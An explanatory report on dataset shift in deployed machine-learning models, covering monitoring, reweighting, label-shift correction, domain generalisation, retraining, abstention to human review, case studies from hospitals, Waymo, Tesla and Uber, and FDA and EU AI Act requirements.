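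More elaborate tests on ImageNet networks found two sources of error. First, even a classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar data could not fully separate the two on the harder collections, so no detector limited to those features could either. Second, when the features contained the necessary information, the detector had no way to identify which ones to use. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

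The argument convincingly explains why these detectors can't offer a guarantee, but it is a weaker reason to stop using them. Li and colleagues accept that the detectors sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. An operator may also care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about where the input came from. Low confidence is more directly relevant to whether the prediction is wrong, though it misses the confident errors that matter most.

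### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used laboratory tests, scans, transfusions and administrative data to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated deployment by training the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and testing it on data from 2019 and 2020.

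The monitor used the approach that worked best in *Failing Loudly*. It compared the model's outputs for new patients with its outputs for earlier ones, so it could detect a harmful shift only if the shift changed the distribution of those outputs. For monitoring over time, it used a moving 14-day window.

Several changes triggered an alarm:

- Patients were younger than those in the training data, or came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions.
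- A model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones. The reverse move did not trigger an alarm.
- One hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ordered. These blood tests help diagnose heart failure and blood clots.

The monitor did not detect a difference in patients' sex or a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals, the kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues had used as an example of dataset shift. It also detected no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with the 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. A monitor that compares long periods can miss a short crisis because the effect is averaged out.

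Some of these alarms did coincide with harm. After the changes in blood testing, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after the change in BNP tests it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Measuring these drops required the recorded deaths, because the alarms showed only that the model's outputs had changed.

They then let the alarm trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, it raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, yet the same study reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of diseases. The figure may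 be a misprint, and the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The researchers also appear to have chosen the retraining settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, which would make the result look better than a hospital could expect.

Retraining the model still required labels, even though the alarm did not. Hospitals learn within two weeks whether a patient has died there, so recent outcomes were available soon after each alarm. For a model that predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years, an equally prompt alarm would come before the hospital had any new outcomes for retraining.

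## Can a model be made to work on the new data?

How far a developer can correct for a shift depends on what they know about the deployment data. If they also know which kind of shift has occurred, they can make some corrections with only unlabelled inputs. Before any deployment data exist, they can only try to train a model that works under many shifts. After release, they can update the model on the cases it is used on.

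### Weighting the training cases

Under covariate shift, a developer can make the training data imitate the deployment data by giving each case the same weight as in weighted conformal prediction:

w(x) = p\*(x) / p0(x)

Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, which stays the same because p(y|x) does. The expected weighted loss in training is then

Σ p0(x) · w(x) · L(x) = Σ p\*(x) · L(x)

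The sums run over all inputs, and the right-hand side is the expected loss in deployment. The average weighted loss on the training cases is therefore an unbiased estimate of that loss, as Liu and colleagues point out.

In the earlier example, where group A's share fell from 90% in training to 30% in deployment, the weights were 1/3 for group A and 7 for group B. Applied to 1,000 held-out cases, with error rates of 5% and 30%, they give

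(900 · 1/3 · 5% + 100 · 7 · 30%) / 1,000 = 22.5%

This is the true error rate in deployment, whereas the unweighted test gave 7.5%. But the weighted estimate is less precise because 100 cases now carry 70% of the weight, which again cuts the effective sample size to 200. Its standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 cases drawn from deployment.

Precision falls quickly as the smaller group gets rarer. If only one of the 1,000 cases came from group B, its weight would be 700 and the effective sample size would be about two. If none did, weighting would be impossible, and the developer would have to collect cases from group B.

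Weights can also change what a model learns, but only if fitting some training cases better means fitting others worse. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. This is often not true of large neural networks, which can classify every training case correctly.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared. They found the same with a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

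Their explanation comes from theory about simpler, linear networks. Once such a network separates the classes, further training moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest cases on either side. That position depends on where the cases lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later analysed the effect formally. In the two-group example, a weight of 7 would do little for a network that already classified its training cases from group B correctly, because its errors are on new cases from that group and weighting adds no new cases to the training data.

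Penalising large network weights and using batch normalisation each restored some of the effect of the importance weights, but dropout did not. Removing some of the cases in one class also changed the predictions. Stopping training early helps too. The language model took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers usually fine-tune it for three or four, so importance weights may still matter in ordinary use. Their effect then depends on when training stops, which is unrelated to the size of the shift. Weighted testing avoids this problem because the 22.5% estimate is valid however the developer trained the model.

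### Correcting the class frequencies

Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new class frequencies from the model's own predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method that works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The method relies on the model's error rates within each class staying the same, which they do when p(x|y) is unchanged.

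Take the earlier diagnostic model, which detects 90% of ill people, clears 90% of healthy ones, and learned from data in which half the people were ill. In deployment, 14% of its results are positive. If π is the share of people who are ill, then

0.14 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

so π = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. Bayes' rule then gives the 32% calculated earlier for a positive result, and the developer can replace the model's 90% with it without a single label from deployment.

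With more than two classes, the same reasoning uses a confusion matrix C. Its entry C_ij is the share of held-out labelled cases that the model puts in class i and that belong to class j. If μ lists the share of deployment cases that the model puts in each class, then

w = C⁻¹ μ

gives the ratio of new to old frequency for every class. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 for ill people and 1.9 for healthy ones. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of this estimator in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper.

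Every class found in deployment must also occur in the training data, and the model must be able to tell the classes apart, or C has no inverse. A weak model magnifies chance variation in the estimate. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the 5% estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. For a model that detected only 55% of ill people and cleared 55% of healthy ones, the error would be about 16 points, making the estimate useless.

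*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with an older one based on maximum likelihood. The older method corrects the model's probabilities using an estimate of the new class frequencies, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats. It treats the model's probabilities as the true ones, so it depends more on good calibration.

Correcting for label shift does harm if the shift is of another kind. In the made-up clinic, wildfire smoke raised the number of coughing patients while the number with flu stayed at 200 per 1,000. The correction would estimate 500 flu cases per 1,000 and raise the estimated chance that a coughing patient has flu from 67% to 89%. The true chance had fallen to 36%, so the uncorrected model would have been more accurate.

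As a partial check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old cases by the estimated ratios and seeing whether their inputs now match the new ones. This would not help the clinic, because with cough as the only input the match is always exact. If the clinic also recorded fevers, the smoke might show up as an excess of coughs without fever. Lipton and colleagues also warn that correcting when nothing has shifted can damage a good model, so they recommend testing for a shift first.

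Lipton and colleagues corrected the classifier by retraining it with the estimated ratios as weights, for only ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Byrd and Lipton later found that the benefit of such weights faded with longer training, and that some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. The original success may have depended on stopping early. Adjusting the classifier's predicted probabilities by Bayes' rule avoids this problem, but those probabilities must be calibrated first.

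### Training for a shift nobody has seen

Research on "domain generalisation" addresses shifts that developers cannot measure in advance. Researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, such as different hospitals or styles of picture, and test it on a domain they left out of training.

One approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group g instead of the average:

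minimise over f: max over g of E_g[loss(f(x), y)]

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the other makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, whereas group DRO selects the first because its error in the worst domain is lower. If deployment mixes the same domains in any proportions, the first model's error rate stays at 30%, but the second's can reach 50%.

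This protection does not cover domains absent from training. Group DRO can also run into the same difficulty as weighting, because a network that makes no training errors has no worst group to improve. Still, knowing the groups can help. In Kumar's experiment with birds and backgrounds, rebalancing the data by group raised worst-group accuracy by more than 28 percentage points.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to remove spurious features. It divides the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier ω that uses them, and searches for features on which the same ω is best in every training domain. Suppose a mark on an X-ray indicates an 80% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and 30% at another, while a certain shadow on the lung indicates 70% at both. No single classifier can make the best use of the mark at both hospitals,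 so IRM should discard it and keep the shadow. But IRM would also keep a spurious feature that was equally useful at every training hospital. A chest tube, for example, might predict a collapsed lung equally well at all of them.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Every method had the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts, and the study trained 45,900 networks. The table shows accuracy on the domains left out of training. CORAL, the best method on average when tuned on the training domains, makes the features' averages and correlations similar across domains. In the coloured digits dataset, the link between colour and label varies by domain.

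| Method | All seven datasets, tuned on training domains | All seven, tuned on the test domain | Coloured digits, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers tuned it. IRM did much better on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the test domain, and a developer who had such data could train on them instead.

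The result is less damaging to these methods than it may appear. In the other six datasets, the domains differ in how the images look but probably not in how images relate to labels, so IRM had little to correct. Group DRO is also not designed to improve average accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open that the methods can sometimes help, but conclude that each one assumes a different kind of invariance and that nobody can test in advance whether it holds.

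### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training has since improved as well. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) trained for longer, started from better pre-trained networks and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. On five of the same datasets, these changes raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 64.2% to 68.9%, slightly above the best earlier method's 68.1%. Adding one of the specialised methods raised accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

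*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of ordinary training on pooled data a "persistent puzzle". It argues that information about the domain is useful when p(y|x) differs between domains. For example, two hospitals may label pneumonia by different rules, and a model that ignores which hospital an X-ray came from has to compromise between them.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks using ordinary training and eight specialised methods. The last column gives the accuracy of models trained on the target domain itself.

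| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

(The first two rows use video, sound and a measure of motion.)

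Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but too harsh for motor faults. A more serious problem is that a developer could not have known which method to choose. The four best results came from three different methods, and one that did well on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, doing worse than ordinary training. Even the best choice left most of the gap to a model trained on the target domain.

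### Adding more varied data

Training on broader data has produced larger gains than changing the training method, as CLIP's results on ObjectNet suggested. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined why by comparing CLIP models trained only on natural photographs with models trained on equally large collections that also included drawings and other artistic renditions. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, whatever the size of the dataset. CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came largely from having trained on those styles.

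This is still a good reason for developers to collect varied data, but such data give little protection against anything they don't include. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say of their own test that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label some.

Developers can also create variety artificially. Randomly changing the colours of training images, for instance, makes colour less useful for predicting the answer. This should improve accuracy after a shift if colour was a spurious feature, but it removes useful information if colour was informative, as it might be in a picture of a skin lesion. The developer therefore has to know whether colour is spurious or informative for the task.

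### Adapting without labels

After release, a model can adjust to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, which is called test-time adaptation. A simple version replaces the averages a network uses to normalise its features with averages from the new data.

Suppose a feature averages 14 in ill patients and 6 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Half the patients are ill, so the overall average is 10, and the model predicts illness above that value. It is right about 98% of the time. A new scanner then adds 5 to every reading, and the model wrongly flags 69% of healthy patients. Subtracting the rise in the overall average from each reading restores the original accuracy.

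Now suppose the scanner stays the same but an outbreak raises the share of ill patients to 90%. The average reading rises to 13.2, although every reading is still correct. Subtracting 3.2 from each reading lowers the average for ill patients to 10.8, barely above the threshold, and the model detects only 66% of them instead of 98%. The adjustment that corrects for a changed scanner therefore causes a serious failure here, where the shift had done no harm.

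Another version changes the network's weights to make it more confident on the new inputs. This can help if most of the network's answers are right, because it moves the boundary between classes away from the new cases. But it reinforces wrong answers as well as right ones, so it can add confident errors. The network can also collapse into giving every input the same answer with 100% confidence, because doing so satisfies the objective perfectly.

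Teterwak and colleagues compared UniDG, a method that updates the model on test data, with their improved version of ordinary training, which used no test data. Both reached an average accuracy of 78.6%. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the tie does not show that adaptation is useless.

### Retraining on new labels

With enough new labels, a developer can correct for any kind of shift, including concept shift. The Toronto hospital model improved when an alarm triggered retraining. A speech recogniser's confidence scores became much more accurate after its correction network learned from 20,000 transcribed recordings.

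Full retraining is not always the best way to update a model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that retraining on recent patients discards knowledge in the old model, can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. Recalibration adjusts only the predicted probabilities, so it needs fewer labels than retraining, but its simplest form cannot improve how the model ranks patients.

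They also followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the number was still 22. Someone who looked only at the overall number might have retrained the model, thinking it had decayed, when the main change was in which patients the hospital screened.

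A second Vanderbilt model, which predicts readmissions, shows why new outcomes can be hard to interpret. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have started to fall relative to the model's predictions. That could mean the model had become miscalibrated or that care had improved. If the hospital uses the predictions to judge its quality, recalibrating the model would hide any improvement in care.

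The problem is worse when the model changes the outcomes, as in the made-up ward where retraining led nurses to stop treating high-risk patients. Davis and colleagues call this "updating away useful signals" and consider it unsolved.

Retraining can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Teterwak and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from photographs, is fine-tuned on sketches, and then has to classify photographs again. Their results suggest that the loss can be large. With ordinary fine-tuning, a large pre-trained vision transformer averaged 61.1%, less than the 64.2% of an older ResNet-50. Their recipe, which keeps the network closer to its starting point, raised the transformer's average to 78.6%. Some of that gain probably came from a better starting network, so forgetting may not explain all of it. A hospital that retrains only on the last two months of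 data risks a similar loss when the season changes.

Some updates need no new outcome data. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals track planned changes, such as new diagnosis codes, so that engineers can translate the inputs before the change takes effect. After an unplanned shift, a hospital may have to wait for enough new data to accumulate before it can update the model. If the hospital bought the model, the licence may not allow recalibration or retraining.

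### Which assumptions can an operator check?

| Remedy | What must hold | Can an operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by input | p(y\|x) is unchanged, and training covers every kind of input | Coverage, partly; p(y\|x) only with labels |
| Correcting class frequencies | p(x\|y) is unchanged, and the model can tell the classes apart | The model's ability, yes; p(x\|y) only partly without labels |
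| Group DRO | New cases come from the training groups, and each group is unchanged | Membership, if recorded; changes within a group only with labels |
| IRM | A relation shared by the training domains also holds in the new one | Only with labels from the new domain |
| More varied training data | The new cases resemble some of the training data | Partly, if the training data are available |
| Adapting without labels | The class mix is stable, or most predictions are right, depending on the method | Only with labels |
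| Retraining | Recent cases resemble future ones, and the model has not distorted the outcomes | The first only in hindsight; the second rarely once staff act on predictions |

A few labels can answer the most important of these questions. Suppose the clinic tests 50 of its coughing patients for flu. It should find about 33 cases if a new booking rule brought in the extra patients, 44 if there is an outbreak, and 18 if the cause is smoke. Fifty tests are far too few to train a new model, but they would usually be enough to show whether the clinic should keep its old probabilities, correct them for label shift, or stop relying on them until it has more data.

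## What should a system do when it cannot trust its prediction?

A system can abstain, which means withholding an unreliable prediction and passing the case to a person or a safe default. Abstention works only if the system's confidence falls when its predictions become unreliable, and if the person or default can handle the cases it passes on.

### When to act and when to ask

Suppose a wrong action costs 100 units and a review by a person costs 5. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p). Acting is cheaper than asking for a review if

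100 × (1 − p) < 5

The two costs are equal at p = 95%, so the system should act at 95% confidence or more and request a review below that. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error cost 1,000 units, the threshold would be 99.5%.

Suppose that after a shift the model reports 97% confidence for a group of cases, but only 80% of its answers are right. Based on the reported confidence, acting without a review has an expected cost of 3 units per case, so a review costing 5 units seems too expensive. The true expected cost of acting is 20 units, four times the cost of a review.

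Overconfidence therefore makes the safeguard fail when it is needed. Better confidence estimates reduce the problem but do not remove it, because calibration tends to get worse after a large shift whichever method is used.

A partial remedy is to review a few cases at random, however confident the model is, which can reveal problems that its confidence scores don't show. If the model is 97% confident in each of 50 cases and that confidence is accurate, reviewers should find one or two errors. If only 80% of the answers are right, they should find about ten. The 50 reviews cost 250 units, as much as two or three errors.

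The simple rule also treats reviewers as always right and available. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, a review costs 15 units on average and the threshold falls to 85%. If they are always right but delays raise the cost of a review to 25 units, the threshold falls to 75%. A threshold that suits an ordinary day may therefore be wrong when a sudden shift sends many cases to the same reviewers.

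### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In Thailand, Google tested a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, and the model was meant to provide one in ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to provide the image quality the model required. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the model had learned from high-resolution images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The model rejected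 more than a fifth of the images, and staff told those patients to come back.

Rejecting a dark or blurred photograph is a reasonable precaution, since it may hide the damage the model is meant to detect. But much of the burden fell on patients, some of whom could not easily take another day off work or make a second journey. A patient who never returned would also go without a diagnosis, which would defeat the purpose of the precaution.

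*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how researchers changed what happened after the model rejected an image. The original procedure automatically referred patients with "ungradable" images to an ophthalmologist. Under the new one, eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if necessary. The model was just as cautious as before, but fewer patients made unnecessary journeys. Beede also points out that clinicians differ in which images they can interpret, so staff may be frustrated when the model rejects an image they could have read themselves.

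*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reported better results from a larger trial, which covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The trial led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many resulted from abstention.

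As a safety measure, specialists also read every image in the trial. This protects patients when the model is confidently wrong as well as when it is unsure, but it takes up the time of specialists, whose shortage was a reason to use the model.

### Many dark traffic lights at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Videos on social media showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

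Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these cars already treated a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests early in its operations, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

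This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and many sent confirmation requests at about the same time. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

A backlog of requests for help can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour and usually receive 50. If a power cut raises the number to 300 an hour, 200 requests are waiting after the first hour, and a car that sends a new one waits two hours for an answer. Requesting help may be the right choice for each car, but the procedure can still fail when hundreds of cars use it at once.

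Stopped cars can also block each other, as Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford Law School, noted of some robotaxis. Staff might then need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which in effect means asking for help less often. This is reasonable if the cars handle these junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that they do, because Waymo does not say how many followed a confirmation from a person. It also does not say how many requests the cars made or how long the delays were.

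A machine that cannot tell what to do often stops by default. This works well for a model that reads scans, because nothing happens until a person looks at the case. But a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a collision, so vehicle designers need a fallback that remains safe if no answer comes, such as pulling over where there is room.

### The crash in Williston

In two fatal crashes, the fallback was a person in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents, investigated both.

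On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a truck turning left across its path. The driver was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required him to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and did not identify this one. It gave no collision warning and did not brake, and the car hit the truck at 74 miles per hour.

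None of the manufacturers that US regulators contacted had designed the emergency braking in their models up to 2016 to handle crossing traffic, so the failure was not unique to Tesla. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was for roads with entry and exit ramps, where crossing traffic would be rare. But the software let drivers use it elsewhere, including on the road where the crash happened.

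The driver did not compensate for the system's limitations. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which led to a chime, but he could silence each one by briefly touching the wheel. Either driver could have seen the other vehicle in time to prevent the crash, and the NTSB found no sign that the Tesla's driver braked or steered.

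The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. It recommended that manufacturers prevent such systems from being used in conditions they were not designed for.

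This recommendation addresses a weakness of abstention based on confidence. If a system fails to detect a truck, it produces no low-confidence prediction about the truck that could trigger abstention. Restricting the system's use by road type could still have prevented the car from relying on a system that could not detect crossing traffic.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed what the automated system recorded.

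| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
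| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

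The changing labels were a sign that the system could not tell what the object was. A cautious design could have slowed the car for any object moving towards its lane, whatever its label. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.

Uber had also designed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard and calculate another route, or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the second ended, the maximum braking allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not permit hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact.

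The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its automated system was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may overstate the benefit. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos that would have shown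 an operator using a phone.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they call the safety culture the official cause, but the finding does support their wider point that organisations shape how safeguards fail.

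The NTSB's conclusions in both cases concern design and supervision, not training data, so the crashes are better evidence about fallbacks than about dataset shift. They show that a human backup may give little protection in a situation the designers did not plan for.

### Why people trust automated advice too much

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cites examples of this from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that people are consistently very poor at watching an automated system for failures.

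People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, which makes accurate systems harder to supervise. Someone checking a system that is wrong once in 20 cases finds errors often enough to see why checking matters, but if it is wrong once in 10,000, they may check for months without finding any. Dataset shift could then raise the error rate while the person still trusts the system based on its performance on the old data.

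People can also accept bad advice when they are paying attention, which is called automation bias. Challen describes a study by Tsai and colleagues in which a computer's interpretation of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, influenced the clinicians reading them even when it was wrong. That system followed rules written by experts, so the problem is not specific to machine learning.

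Automation bias reduces the value of a review. In the earlier example, a review cost 5 units, and 20% of the model's answers were wrong. Suppose the reviewer sees those answers first and accepts half of the wrong ones. The expected cost of a review is then

5 + 100 × 20% × 50% = 15

This is still better than the 20 units for acting without review, but most of the benefit is gone. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer might help, though it would take more of their time.

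Long-term use of a model could further weaken the human backup. Challen finds limited evidence that clinicians lose existing skills, but clearer evidence that people trained with decision support fail to learn to work without it. A hospital that relies on a model for years might therefore have fewer staff who can take over when the model becomes unreliable.

People and models can still work well together. Challen also cites studies in which clinicians did better with a model's help than without it, and recommends that trials routinely make this comparison. To test the safeguard against shift, such a trial would also need cases on which the model is confidently wrong, because it is hard to measure how well people catch errors when the model makes very few.

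### What the law asks of developers and users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to plan changes to a model in advance. Its final guidance of December 2024 describes a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

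This makes it easier to retrain a model when patients or equipment change. But the plan must specify changes to the model in advance, so an unexpected shift may require one that the plan does not cover. The guidance also does not require manufacturers to submit a plan.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor a model's performance in use, including the effects of changing input data. In September 2025 the agency asked the public for advice on how to measure performance in practice and detect such changes, which suggests that it had not settled on a method. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. However, a confident misdiagnosis may go unreported because nobody realises that the model was wrong.

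The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear directly on dataset shift:

- **Article 10** requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also take account of the places and settings in which people will use it.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Developers can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and systems that keep learning after release must limit harmful feedback loops.
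- **Article 72** requires developers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor its operation and, where they control the input data, ensure that those data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since seven warnings did not keep the Williston driver's attention on the road. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules, so these duties do not apply to them directly.

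Most of the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

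The three articles leave questions about shift to developers and technical standards. They do not specify how to measure whether data are "sufficiently representative", or how large a fall in accuracy should lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a system. They do not require a model's confidence to fall when its accuracy does. Article 72 requires monitoring but does not specify how many predictions a developer must check against the correct answers. A developer who tracks only inputs and confidence scores could therefore collect a lot of data and still miss a concept shift.
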